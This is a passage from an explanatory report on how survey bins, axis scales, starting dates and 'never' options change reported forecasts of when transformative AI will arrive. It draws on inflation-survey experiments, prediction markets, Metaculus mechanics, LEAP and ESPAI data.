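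In the first experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sporting and weather outcomes. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, the researchers divided the range of each outcome into four intervals. They then merged the two lowest for one trading group and the two highest for the other, so every trader saw three. For the temperature in Münster, one group's prices implied a 35.4% chance of 20–23.9°C and a 49.6% chance of 24°C or more, a total of 85% for 20°C or more. The other group, which saw 20°C or more as a single interval, priced it at 70.7%. On average, the two separate intervals together were priced higher than the combined one by 15 points for weather, 23 for sport and 27 for finance.

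The other experiment lasted several weeks and had 456 participants, who bet on basketball playoffs and the football World Cup. In an example from Caltech, where Camerer works, one group could bet on the Miami Heat getting 4–7 wins or 8–11 wins, and the other on 4–11 wins. Across the basketball markets, people's own probability judgments for the separate intervals added up to a median of 20 points more than those for the combined interval. For the World Cup, the difference was 15 points. The gap remained even after weeks of trading and watching the games.

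Sonnemann and colleagues also analysed 153 markets on economic statistics, which Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran for professional traders. The prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities for all the intervals. This matters for AI forecasts because the traders were well informed and had a lot to lose. The markets are weaker evidence than the experiments because traders were not randomly assigned different intervals, and the prices might lean towards equal probabilities for other reasons.

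Horse races offer a similar natural comparison. If bettors lean toward an even split, which gives each horse 20% in a field of five and 9% in a field of eleven, they should overrate long shots more in smaller fields. Data on 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001 showed this pattern. But a weak horse may also have a better real chance against four rivals than against ten, so the pattern supports partition dependence only if it compares horses with the same chance of winning in fields of different sizes, as in Caltech's description.

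### Bins in inflation surveys

The closest parallel to date bins comes from central banks, several of which ask households to divide 100% probability among ranges of inflation over the next 12 months. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, tested 13 layouts on 1,301 Americans in December 2021, with about 100 people for each. A revised version appeared in *Quantitative Economics* (Becker, Dürsch and Eife, 2026).

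Their starting point was the scale that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses. It has ten bins, with cuts at −12%, −8%, −4%, −2%, 0%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 12%. The bins near zero are half as wide as the other closed ones, so more of them fit into that part of the scale. In some versions, Becker and colleagues split or merged the bins around zero without changing the overall range:

| Range of inflation | Bins in the standard layout | Average probability | Bins in the changed layout | Average probability |
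|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2% to 2% | 2 | 13.0% | 4 | 17.3% |
| −4% to 4% | 4 | 34.5% | 2 | 26.6% |
| −8% to 8% | 6 | 68.5% | 2 | 58.9% |

The range received more probability whenever it contained more bins. The first difference might be due to chance (p = 0.055), but splitting the centre further raised the probability for the same range to 20.5%, a statistically significant increase. Germany's central bank repeated that test with about 1,360 households per layout in June 2022, and the probability rose from 5.7% to 8.8%. The proportional increase was just over 50% in both countries.

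Other versions kept ten bins but moved the whole scale up or down. Consumer prices had risen 7.2% in the year to December 2021, and only one of the 101 people with the standard layout expected them to fall over the next year. On average, this group gave falling prices a probability of 9.3%. The average was 35.7% when the scale was moved down 12 points, which put nine of the ten bins below zero. It was 3.0% when the scale was moved up 12 points, which left only one bin for falling prices. A date scale that starts in 2030 and one that starts in 2050 would differ in much the same way.

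Becker and colleagues also varied the width of the bins. Respondents used about six bins on average, whatever the width, although they would have needed fewer wide bins to report a fixed belief. Doubling the width of all the bins therefore doubled the average uncertainty in their forecasts, from a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points to 6.1, and halving it reduced the uncertainty to 1.8. If AI forecasters respond the same way, replacing five-year bins with ten-year bins would make them look about twice as unsure of the date. This could mislead a planner who uses the spread of a forecast to judge how soon AI might plausibly arrive.

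Under the mixture model, the three comparisons in the table imply values of λ between 0.3 and 0.5, so the 0.4 in the worked example is reasonable for members of the public. But the model fits the results for falling prices poorly. It gives every bin at least λ/n, so with λ at 0.4 the five standard bins for falling prices would have received at least 20% between them. Americans gave them only 9.3%. People evidently spread their probability less evenly across bins when they have good reason to rule something out.

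This probably makes the logarithmic table above too extreme at the near end. In the model, the forecaster reports a 7.8% chance of transformative AI within 15 months, although she believes the chance is 1.9%. A person who is confident that it won't arrive that soon could leave the first bin almost empty. Her reported median would then be later than 8.5 years, and the gap between the two layouts would shrink. The model is more believable in the middle of the scale, where most people have no strong reason to prefer one decade to the next.

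A respondent's earlier answers can also bias later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava and colleagues (2016) extend the mixture with two anchors from a person's previous answers and use it to estimate the size of each bias in two data sets. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about several milestones in a row, so a respondent who has just filled in one set of bins may partly copy those answers into the next.

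### When knowledge helps

Fox and Clemen ran five studies and found that partition dependence was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. The model would predict this if knowledge reduces λ, since an informed person has more reason to move away from the even split. They also found partition dependence among leading specialists in decision analysis, whose work includes getting probabilities out of other people, so familiarity with probability apparently isn't enough to prevent it.

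The inflation experiment found even less evidence that knowledge protects respondents from the effect of layout. Becker and colleagues checked whether that effect was smaller for people who were better educated, more financially literate or aware of the Federal Reserve's inflation target. They found a few significant differences for particular layouts but no consistent pattern. This conflicts with Fox and Clemen less than it seems to, because about 100 people per layout was enough to detect only a large difference between informed and uninformed respondents, and because someone can know the official target without having thought about next year's inflation.

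Bin width seems to affect how much uncertainty even professional inflation forecasters report. Becker and colleagues, who acknowledge that professionals might do better than households, cite an analysis by Glas and Hartmann of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists for probabilities in bins. When the bins became half as wide, the economists used only slightly more of them rather than twice as many, and their reported uncertainty fell noticeably.

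AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but their knowledge would help here only if they had formed an opinion about the date before seeing the bins. The few ESPAI respondents who had thought extensively about the timing may have done so. The rest are probably closer to the households in the inflation survey, who had heard of inflation but had perhaps never put a number on it. Superforecasters are more like the decision analysts because they have a lot of practice with probabilities, which may reduce the effect of the bins without removing it.

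### Bins as a hint

It may be partly reasonable for respondents to let the bins influence their forecasts, though the discussion so far has treated this as a mistake. A respondent who knows little about inflation might assume that a central bank puts the likely values in the middle of its scale, so it would be sensible for her to adjust her forecast. Similarly, an AI researcher who sees bins divided at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years could infer that the survey designers think in decades, and that she is unusual if she expects transformative AI in three years. Bins that begin with the next 15 months would suggest that her forecast is not unusual.

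Becker and colleagues give one argument for this reading. Moving the scale down by 12 points lowered the average forecast by 5.9 points, while moving it up by the same amount raised it by only 2.6. A mechanical pull of constant strength should have had the same effect in both directions, but people who combine a hint with what they already know could react unevenly. The argument isn't very strong, because the lowest scale put all positive inflation into a single open-ended bin. The researchers had to assume how far this bin extended to calculate an average, and they advise caution with that scale's results. For the smaller shifts of 4 points, the effects in the two directions did not differ significantly.

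Better evidence suggests that the distortion lies mostly in how people fill in bins, not in what they learn about inflation from the scale. After filling in the bins, respondents said whether they expected prices to rise or fall and then gave a single number for inflation. Shifting the scale had no significant effect on either answer. At least 93 of the 98 or 99 people in each shifted group expected prices to rise, even in the group that had just given falling prices a probability of 35.7%. If they had learned something about inflation from the scale, they should have used it again a minute later. A weak hint could still have affected the later answers by too little to detect.

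A survey designer could test this by telling some respondents that a computer had picked the bins at random. The layout would then carry no information, so any remaining effect would have to be a mistake. If the bins only distort what forecasters report, an analyst who knows λ can in principle correct the forecasts by working back to what the forecasters believe. If the bins also change those beliefs, there may be no opinion unaffected by the bins to recover, and the results partly reflect the survey designer's own opinion.

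### What carries over to AI dates

No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns forecasters different date bins for the arrival of transformative AI. The effect very probably has the same direction for these forecasts, because it has appeared among students, households, traders and specialists, for events days away and a year away, and for quantities that people divide into ranges as they would dates. A survey that split the next decade into more bins, and left the rest of its layout unchanged, would probably report a higher chance of arrival within that decade.

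The size of the effect is much harder to guess. Bins could sway forecasts of AI dates more than forecasts of inflation, because forecasters see the inflation rate every month and can't check their expectations about transformative AI in the same way. Designers also have a wider range of reasonable layouts to choose from. Few would centre an inflation scale on −12%, but a careful designer might choose either layout in the worked example, though one places one-sixth of its bins within the first 10 years and the other places two-thirds there. But some AI forecasters have settled views and would keep to them even when the bins don't fit. The inflation and market data don't show which of these matters more, so a λ estimated from households shouldn't be used to correct a survey of AI researchers.

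The main ESPAI figures don't depend on bins, because respondents type in years or probabilities. Polls that offer date ranges are more likely to be affected by the choice of ranges, even when each person picks only one. Becker and colleagues cite research going back to 1985 in which shifting the ranges in such questions also shifted people's choices. The Cybernews poll, for example, covered the present and the next five years with three options. If it had offered one option for that period and several for the decades after it, fewer people would probably have chosen the near term, though no experiment shows how many fewer.

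## What does a logarithmic scale do that a linear one does not?

Metaculus users draw a curve over a time axis instead of filling in bins, but the question's creator still has to choose the axis's scale. On a *linear scale*, each inch covers the same number of years. On a *logarithmic scale*, each inch multiplies the waiting time by the same factor, so the span from 1 to 2 years ahead takes up as much space as the span from 32 to 64.

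A consistent forecaster would report the same distribution of arrival dates on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The scale matters more for someone who is very unsure and spreads her probability along most of the axis, or who adjusts the curve until it looks about right.

### An even spread on each scale

Suppose the axis runs from 1 to 64 years ahead, and a forecaster spreads her probability evenly along it. Her forecast depends heavily on the scale:

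| Years ahead | Even spread on a linear scale | Even spread on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| 2–4 | 3.2% | 16.7% |
| 4–8 | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| 8–16 | 12.7% | 16.7% |
| 16–32 | 25.4% | 16.7% |
| 32–64 | 50.8% | 16.7% |
| Median | 32.5 years | 8 years |

If a forecaster spreads probability evenly along an axis that runs from a to b years ahead, the median is (a + b)/2 on a linear scale and √(ab) on a logarithmic one. For an axis from 1 to 64 years, those medians are 32.5 and 8 years. The chance of arrival within 4 years is about 5% on the linear scale and 33% on the logarithmic one.

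An even spread of probability is not neutral on either scale. On the linear scale, it puts half the probability more than 32 years away. On the logarithmic scale, the probability per year falls steadily, so the first few years on the axis always get more than any later period of the same length. A commenter in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, an online discussion in which people posted their own distributions up to 2100, objected to a forecast with this property, arguing that there is good evidence against AGI in the next few months or years, so the probability should rise to a bump before it declines.

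Forecasters who fill in bins tend to drift towards giving each bin an equal share of the probability. If people who draw curves also drift towards spreading probability evenly along the axis, a logarithmic scale would usually give earlier dates than a linear one with the same endpoints. No one seems to have tested this with AI dates.

### One bell curve on two axes

Metaculus users shape a bell curve with the slider, and can combine up to five such curves with different weights. Metaculus explains that the curve shows probability "per unit of length". On a logarithmic axis, a unit of length covers more years the further it is into the future, so the curve's peak does not mark the most likely year.

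The forecaster from the bins example has a lognormal belief with a median of 10 years. On a logarithmic axis, her belief is a symmetrical bell that peaks at 10 years. On a linear axis, it is a lopsided curve that peaks at about 3.7 years. Both plots are correct, but someone who takes the highest point as the forecast will get a different date from each.

The slider can also give a forecaster a different belief from the one she had in mind. Suppose she centres a single curve on 8 years and drags the left-hand marker, which sets the 25% quantile, to 4 years. She then leaves the curve symmetrical because it looks reasonable. Metaculus uses a logistic curve, in which the 90% quantile is twice as far from the centre as the 75% quantile. If the axis is long enough to show the whole curve, her forecast is:

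| Cumulative probability | Years ahead, linear axis | Years ahead, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 75% | 12 | 16 |
| 90% | 16 | 32 |
| 99% | 25 | 145 |

The two forecasts agree up to the median and then diverge quickly. A forecaster who thinks of her curve as "8 years, give or take 4" has the linear column in mind, but if she drew the curve on a logarithmic axis, it means "8 years, give or take a factor of two", with a 10% chance that the wait is longer than 32 years.

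Small differences in the shape of the curve also matter more on a logarithmic axis. Metaculus announced in *Numerical question updates* that it was replacing its normal curve with a logistic one, partly because the logistic curve has somewhat thicker tails. In the example, this change moves the 99% quantile from 22 to 25 years on the linear axis, but from 87 to 145 years on the logarithmic one. The median stays at 8 years throughout, so a headline that gives only the median would not show these differences.

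### Which scale suits a waiting time?

The main argument for a logarithmic scale is that uncertainty about the pace of progress is multiplicative. Suppose a forecaster thinks each doubling of some capability will take between 4 and 12 months. A milestone that requires three doublings would then take between 1 and 3 years, and one that requires 24 would take between 8 and 24 years. The second range is eight times as wide in years, but in both the latest date is three times as far away as the earliest, so the two ranges have the same length on a logarithmic scale.

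If D is the distance to the milestone and k is the pace, the waiting time is T = D/k, so ln T = ln D − ln k. Uncertainty about the pace therefore widens the range of ln T by the same amount whether the milestone is near or far. This holds whenever a faster pace shortens every stage of the path to the milestone by the same factor, even if growth isn't exponential.

A linear scale fits better when the uncertainty about a date doesn't grow with the length of the wait. If a milestone depends on a data centre that is due to open in 2031 and could be up to two years late, the uncertainty is two years, however far away 2031 is. Transformative AI probably depends on both kinds of wait, but most forecasters are unsure of the pace of research itself, which favours the logarithmic scale.

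Some actual forecasts also look roughly logarithmic. A reader of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, which reports the AGI forecasts of a group of experienced forecasters, plotted the group's cumulative probabilities against the logarithm of the number of years since 2022. The points lay close to a straight line, as they would if the forecasters had spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. But many curves would fit so few points, and the line must eventually flatten because a probability can't exceed 100%. The plot suggests how these forecasters think about dates, but it doesn't test whether their forecasts are right.

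The case for a logarithmic scale would be stronger if forecasters were about as good at telling 5 years from 10 as at telling 20 years from 40. This is hard to check. The blogger niplav studied how accuracy changes when forecasts are made further ahead, using data from Metaculus and another forecasting site, PredictionBook, but knew of no large set of forecasts made more than ten years ahead with known outcomes.

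A logarithmic scale also gives more detail about the near term, where planners usually need it. Someone deciding when to have safety rules ready cares more about the difference between 2 and 4 years than between 42 and 44. Metaculus stores a forecast on a continuous scale as 201 cumulative probabilities, which normally divide the axis into 200 equal steps. If the axis runs from 1 to 64 years ahead, each step on a linear scale covers nearly 4 months. On a logarithmic scale, the first step covers about 8 days and the last about 16 months.

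The main argument for a linear scale is that it is easier to read. Everyone has seen a timeline with equally spaced years, but few people regularly read logarithmic axes, and a forecaster who misreads the axis will submit a forecast she doesn't believe. A logarithmic scale also gives extra room to the next few years, which might suggest that the designer expects the milestone soon. But a linear axis from 2026 to 2126 gives only a tenth of its length to the years up to 2036, where many forecasters now put much of their probability.

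### The starting date

A logarithmic scale needs a starting date because it applies to the length of a wait, which can double from 4 years to 8, and that length depends on when the counting starts. Doubling a calendar year such as 2030 makes no sense. The natural starting date is the day the forecaster answers, but a question that stays open for years may keep the starting date it had when it opened.

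On a logarithmic scale, the length of a period depends on the year the scale counts from. If it counts from 2026, the period from 2027 to 2036 runs from 1 to 10 years, and its length in natural-log units is ln(10/1) ≈ 2.30. If it counts from 2020, the same period runs from 7 to 16 years, and its length is ln(16/7) ≈ 0.83, a little more than a third as long.

Suppose both axes start one year after their starting date and run to 2126:

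| | Counting from 2026 | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the axis for 2021–2027 | – | 42% |
| Share of the axis for 2027–2036 | 50% | 18% |
| Share of the axis for 2036–2126 | 50% | 41% |
| Median of an even spread from 2027 onwards | 2036 | 2047 |

As a logarithmic question ages, it loses the advantage of showing the near future in detail. The most detailed part of the older axis covers years that have already passed. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly along the part still in the future has a median of 2047, 11 years later than on the newer axis.

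Where the axis begins also affects the median of an evenly spread forecast. The axis can't begin at the starting date, because zero has no logarithm, so the designer has to choose a first mark. If probability is spread evenly along a logarithmic axis from 1 year to 64 years, the median is 8 years. If the axis begins at 1 month instead, the median falls to 2.3 years, although the designer has added only 11 months.

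A designer can soften these effects by counting from a date well before the axis begins. If the axis runs from a to b and the scale counts from a date z, the middle of the axis is at z + √((a − z)(b − z)). For an axis from 2027 to 2090, this gives:

| Scale | Middle of the axis |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic, counting from 2026 | 2034 |
| Logarithmic, counting from 2006 | 2048 |
| Logarithmic, counting from 1926 | 2055 |
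| Linear | 2058 |

A logarithmic scale gets closer to a linear one the further back its starting date is. Two surveys could both use logarithmic scales with midpoints 20 years apart, so a reader needs to know the starting date to interpret either one.

### How Metaculus scales its questions

Metaculus chooses between linear and logarithmic scales question by question. It stores the two ends of the range for each continuous question, along with a "zero point", which a developer guide on skills.sh describes as the setting for logarithmic scales. The zero point corresponds to the date z in the formula above.

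Some questions can't use a logarithmic scale that counts from zero, because their answers can be zero or negative. *CAGR GDP Growth Per Capita* (RyanBeck, 2022) asks Metaculus users to forecast the growth of world income per person, on a range from −5% to 10%. Its scale is linear, with no stored zero point. A waiting time is always positive, so the designer of an AI date question can use either scale.

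Metaculus's best-known AGI question asks when the first general AI system will be announced. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, shows a range from 2020 to 2079 and a community estimate of September 2032. On a linear axis covering that range, the estimate would be about a fifth of the way along. On a logarithmic axis that covers the same range but counts years from 2019, it would be nearly two-thirds of the way along, and about half of the axis would cover dates before 2027. The same estimate could therefore look early on the linear axis and rather late on the logarithmic one.

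Metaculus also requires every forecast to rise by at least 0.005 percentage points at each of the 200 steps, or 1 point in total. Its *Scores FAQ* describes this as adding a thin, even layer of probability to each forecast. The layer is even along the axis, so a logarithmic scale puts more of it in the near future than a linear one does. One percentage point barely affects the median, but it could matter to someone studying very small chances of arrival within a year.

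### The mpox forecasts of 2022

The best evidence about how people use a logarithmic slider comes from disease forecasts. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,275 forecasts that 442 Metaculus users made between May and July 2022. Three questions used a base-10 logarithmic scale and asked for the number of cases in Europe, the United States and Canada. Two used a linear scale and asked how many countries and how many US states would report a case. A sixth was a yes-or-no question about whether the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

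Individual forecasts made on the logarithmic scale looked like bell curves on the screen. When McAndrew and colleagues converted them to numbers of cases, most had a long tail towards very high counts, and the tail was longer the further ahead people were forecasting. Forecasts made on the linear scale had hardly any skew.

This skew isn't itself a mistake. An outbreak grows by multiplication, so a forecaster might reasonably allow for ten times as many cases as expected, while the number of US states with a case can't exceed 50. It is more suspicious that forecasts on the logarithmic scale stayed wide as the deadline approached, even though much less could still change and forecasts on the linear scale narrowed.

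A week before the deadline, Canada had already reported 260 cases, and a running total can hardly fall. Yet the combined forecast still gave a 10% chance to a final count of 38 or fewer. On another question, one user complained that about 35% of the community's probability was on impossible numbers.

McAndrew and colleagues think the logarithmic scale is the most likely reason the forecasts stayed so wide. They also blame the site's rule that users can't give any value a probability of zero. If the minimum was as small in 2022 as it is now, that rule can explain only a little of the width, because a minimum that adds up to 1 percentage point over the whole range can't put 10% of the probability below 38.

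Old forecasts may explain more. McAndrew and colleagues weighted every user equally in the combined forecast, and users typically last revised their forecasts about a week after first making them. Many of the curves in the final weeks were therefore probably drawn when 38 cases in Canada was still a reasonable guess. This would affect the case counts more than the numbers of states, because cases grew faster. Old forecasts don't explain the skew in individual forecasts, which came from the curves people drew.

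The wide forecasts made on the logarithmic scale scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Most users had underestimated the outbreak, and the long tails of these forecasts happened to reach the true numbers. If the outbreak had died out early, the same tails would have made the scores worse.

On a date axis, the long tail extends toward later years. A Metaculus user who draws a symmetric bell curve around 2032 on a logarithmic axis may give the 2060s more probability than she intends. We can't tell from the mpox data how often this happens, because users answered different questions on the two scales. McAndrew and colleagues call for an experiment that asks the same questions on both scales, with random assignment. No one appears to have published such an experiment for AI dates.

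### A poll with uneven steps

Some designers build a roughly logarithmic scale by hand. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around the end of 2025, offered users a slider with 21 positions. The first five were one year apart, from 2026 to 2030, and the steps then widened. The middle position was 2050, the nineteenth was 2300, and the last two were "later" and "never". Each user chose the year by which they gave the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived.

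The median answer for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts was 2035. The poll's author estimated that a continuous scale, with no gaps between positions, would have given about 2034. It is harder to tell whether the layout pulled answers towards the near future, because everyone saw the same slider.

One user who claimed to have no idea of the date used a random number generator to pick a number between 1 and 275, roughly the span of the poll in years. The first draw was 133, which meant 2158, and a second draw gave 2083. Drawing this way treats every year as equally likely, as an even spread on a linear scale does, and the median is 2163. Picking one of the 21 slider positions at random would also have expressed no opinion, but the median would have been 2050, more than a century earlier.

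The slider also confused people. Users couldn't see which year they were choosing without checking a list, and the forum's software displayed one vote for 2029 as "70% 2026", apparently because 2029 is seven of the ten steps from the slider's midpoint (2050) to 2026. A reader could easily have mistaken this for a 70% chance of arrival in 2026. Designers who use uneven steps can avoid the problem by showing the chosen year next to the slider.

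### Percentages and small odds

Probability scales can also be linear or logarithmic. On a linear scale from 0 to 100%, the midpoint is 50%, and probabilities below 1% take up one-hundredth of the length. On a logarithmic scale from 1 in 100 million to 100%, the midpoint is 1 in 10,000, and probabilities below 1% take up three-quarters of the length.

The Forecasting Research Institute used two question formats to ask members of the public for the probability of human extinction. One used a percentage scale, and the other gave very small odds as examples. People who saw the small odds gave far lower estimates. Many of those who used percentages may have chosen a small whole number to mean "very unlikely", without intending to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in a million.

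The test doesn't show that the percentage answers were too high. The examples of small odds may have anchored people to answers lower than what they believed. To separate the effect of the scale from that of the examples, a designer would have to show both groups the same examples and change only the scale they answer on.

For AI dates, separating small probabilities matters most at the early end of the distribution. Among ESPAI respondents who were given fixed years, the median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, which could mean anything from 1 in 250 to 1 in a million. A scale that includes small odds might separate those beliefs, but it would probably have little effect on the date at which a forecaster's probability reaches 50%.

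## What happens to the chance that it comes very late or never?

A time axis has to end somewhere, and most forecasters have some probability left over when it does. The invented forecaster from the opening section gives 20% to dates after 2076 or to "never". If a question's dates stop at 2076, the designer can treat that 20% in several ways:

- A *closed range* allows no later dates, so she has to fit 100% of her probability before the end of 2076.
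- An *open last bin* collects everything later, including "never".
- A separate "never" answer splits that last bin in two.
- A *two-part question* first asks for the probability of arrival by 2076, then asks when, assuming that it happens.

The table shows the dates an analyst would read off her answers, supposing that 6 of her 20 points belong to "never".

| Design | What she reports beyond 2076 | Median | 75% date | 90% date |
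|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed range | Nothing | 2041 | 2056 | 2068 |
| Open last bin | 20% later or never | 2046 | 2071 | After 2076, or never |
| Separate "never" | 14% later, 6% never | 2046 | 2071 | After 2076 |
| Two-part, second part only | 20%, in the first part | 2041 | 2056 | 2068 |

If she scales up all her other probabilities by the same factor, 1/0.8, the closed range makes her reported median five years too early, 2041 instead of 2046, because she reports 50% for the date at which she believes 40%. In general, if F(c) is her probability of arrival by the cutoff c, her reported date for probability p is her own date for p × F(c). Her 90% date moves much further, from 2126 to 2068, because her probability of arrival rises very slowly at late dates. She could instead put the extra 20 points just before the cutoff, which would leave her median at 2046, and the designer can't tell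 which she did.

The closed range and the second part of the two-part question give identical dates, but the two-part question also records the 80%, so an analyst can undo the shift.

### What counts as never

A forecaster may think a milestone is impossible, expect governments to ban the research, or expect a catastrophe to end it. In footnotes to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, members of the Samotsvety forecasting group put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80–90%. They attributed the remaining 10–20% to catastrophe, and added in one footnote that the risk rises as people use more advanced AI, for example in nuclear command and control.

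ESPAI tells respondents to its HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption, which removes much of the chance that HLMI comes very late or never. If a forecaster sees a 15% chance that a catastrophe will prevent HLMI, excluding that possibility raises a 50% probability of HLMI by a given date to about 59% (50 ÷ 0.85). Adamczewski notes that the FAOL questions don't include this instruction, so FAOL respondents may still account for catastrophes in their answers.

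A fixed-probabilities question without a "never" answer can force people to invent dates, as probably happened in the survey on subjective experience by Dreksler and colleagues. At least half of the public gave "never" a probability of 25% or more, so they could not consistently give any date a 90% probability. Yet at least half of those asked for a 90% date named 2075 or earlier. Unless these two groups barely overlap, many people named a year that contradicted their own answer about "never".

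Adding a "never" bin solves this problem but creates a smaller one. The far end of the scale now has two bins, which can inflate the total probability reported there. In the earlier example with six linear bins and an assumed pull towards equal shares, the forecaster reported 9.9% for "more than 50 years, or never", although she believed the probability was 5.4%. If the designer splits that bin in two, the same model gives 14.7% for the two bins together. Her reported median rises only from about 16 years to about 17.

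### LEAP's two-part question

The LEAP wave of spring 2026 used the two-part design. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To drop the assumption, multiply each of these by 80%:

| By | Assuming AGI before 2100 | Without that assumption |
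|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The probability by 2050 is only 40%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 rows reaches 50% halfway, which puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058. The same method moves the 25% date only from 2039 to about 2042, but moves the 75% date from 2065 to around 2090. The 2090 estimate is rough and probably somewhat late, because forecasters usually give less probability to more distant years. The probability does not reach 90% before 2100.

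The remaining 20% covers AGI in 2100 or later, no AGI ever, and AGI that the panel fails to recognise. The question doesn't separate these, so it can't show how many experts think AGI is impossible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for these results includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The text below it states the condition, but someone who reads only the heading will probably think experts consider AGI as likely as not to arrive by 2050. They would also think LEAP's date is only 3 years later than the 2047 date for HLMI from ESPAI's 2023 round. Without the condition, the gap is about 10 years, although the two surveys also differ in their milestones and respondents.

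Superforecasters also gave a median of 80% for the first part, and 2047 for the second. If their probabilities after the median are spread out like the experts', their unconditional median is 2054 or 2055.

### Why the medians may not multiply

This arithmetic treats the median expert as one person, but the expert in the middle on the first part need not be in the middle on the second. Suppose a panel has three members. For AGI before 2100, their probabilities are 30%, 80% and 100%. For arrival by 2050, assuming it comes before 2100, they are 20%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the two medians gives 80% × 50% = 40%, but the true median depends on who gave which answers:

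| Who gave which answers | The three products | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30% with 20%, 80% with 50%, 100% with 90% | 6%, 40%, 90% | 40% |
| 30% with 50%, 80% with 20%, 100% with 90% | 15%, 16%, 90% | 16% |
| 30% with 20%, 80% with 90%, 100% with 50% | 6%, 72%, 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians gives the exact result in the first row, where the members rank in the same order on both parts. Real experts probably come fairly close to this, since someone who is nearly certain of AGI this century is also likely to expect it early. The estimate of 2057 or 2058 is therefore reasonable, but an analyst who has the individual answers should multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median.

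### The upper limit on Metaculus

A Metaculus question can have closed or open limits. Users can't put any probability beyond a closed limit. To put probability beyond an open limit, they can drag the slider all the way to one side, or place one of several curves there and adjust its weight. The table below the graph then lists that probability next to the median and the quartiles.

A closed limit also caps the median. A user who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2090 can't report this on a range that closes in 2079. If such users fit their forecasts into the range anyway, the displayed community median will probably be too early. An open limit lets them assign probability to dates beyond the range. The community median then falls inside the range if at least half of the combined probability does. Otherwise, we know only that it lies beyond the limit.

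Closing the upper limit of the date range has little effect when few people expect a very late date. An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has an open limit at the end of 2199, with 2.3% of the community's probability beyond it. The median was November 2031, and the middle half of the probability ran from June 2027 to April 2042. If the limit had been closed and the probability before it scaled up to total 100%, the median would have moved about two and a half months earlier. In Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026, the range ends in 2079, so closing the limit would matter more because more dates lie beyond it.

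For dates after an open upper limit, Metaculus collects only the total probability and scores it like a yes-or-no question. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster had an upper limit of 29 March 2022. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as later than that date. A user who expected a flight the next month and a user who expected the booster never to fly could have entered the same forecast and received the same score. On an AGI question that ends in 2079, people who expect AGI in 2085 would be indistinguishable from people who think it impossible.

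According to an old Metaculus notice, users once couldn't set the out-of-range percentage by hand because the site calculated it from the tail of the curve they drew. A user who thought "in the 2030s or not at all" could raise her chance of "not at all" only by widening the curve or moving it later, which also gave more probability to decades she considered unlikely. She can now use several curves to put 80% on the 2030s and 20% beyond the limit.

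Metaculus's advice on choosing a range is hard to follow for AGI. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend an open limit if there is even a small chance of an answer outside the range, and a range just wide enough to make such an answer very unlikely. If forecasters give 20% to dates after 2099 or "never", as LEAP's median expert does, the range would have to extend for centuries to meet the second recommendation, and even that would fail if most of the 20% belongs to "never". A linear axis from 2026 to 2526, divided into Metaculus's 200 steps, would have steps of two and a half years. An open limit at a nearer date would keep more detail where most of the probability lies.

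### Answers of a million years

ESPAI respondents with fixed probabilities could type any number of years. A few of them typed enormous ones, as Adamczewski shows by listing means and medians for the 2023 round:

| Years until a 50% probability | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| FAOL | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |

The lowest 85% of the FAOL answers were all 200 years or less, so they add at most 170 years to the mean (0.85 × 200). The rest of the mean comes from the other 15% of answers, and could come from just one of them. In a group of 1,000 people, a single answer of 784 million years would raise the mean by 784,000 years.

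Such answers barely affect the median. It would be 70 years whether the most sceptical respondent typed 300 or a billion. An analyst can therefore count "never" as later than every date. The group still has a median year as long as fewer than half of the respondents answer "never". Leaving those respondents out would make the median too early. If 15 of 100 people answer "never" and the analyst drops them, the middle answer becomes the 43rd earliest instead of roughly the 50th.

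ESPAI's published dates avoid the inflated mean because Grace and colleagues average the probabilities at each date, not the years. Someone who answers "a billion years" can lower the group's probability for 2100 only by her share of the average. The choice between a mean and a median still matters when combining forecasts, and the upper quantiles are still sensitive to a minority of respondents. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, FAOL reaches 50% in 2110 but 80% only in 2843. If a fifth of respondents think FAOL has almost no chance of arriving in the next eight centuries, the average can't pass 80% in that time, however certain everyone else is.

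Some of that distant probability comes from the fitted curves. A person who gave the median fixed-years answers for FAOL (0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) would put 90% of her probability after year 50, the last date on the form. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years matches her answers almost perfectly, giving 0.5%, 2.0% and 10.0%. The curve reaches 50% after about 158 years and 90% after about 366, although she gave no opinion on any date beyond year 50.

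Her three answers could mean either that FAOL will probably come around 2100 or that it will probably never come. A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so fitting one to her answers turns "never" into "very late". Asking her for the probability that FAOL ever happens would distinguish the two beliefs.

### What a single median leaves out

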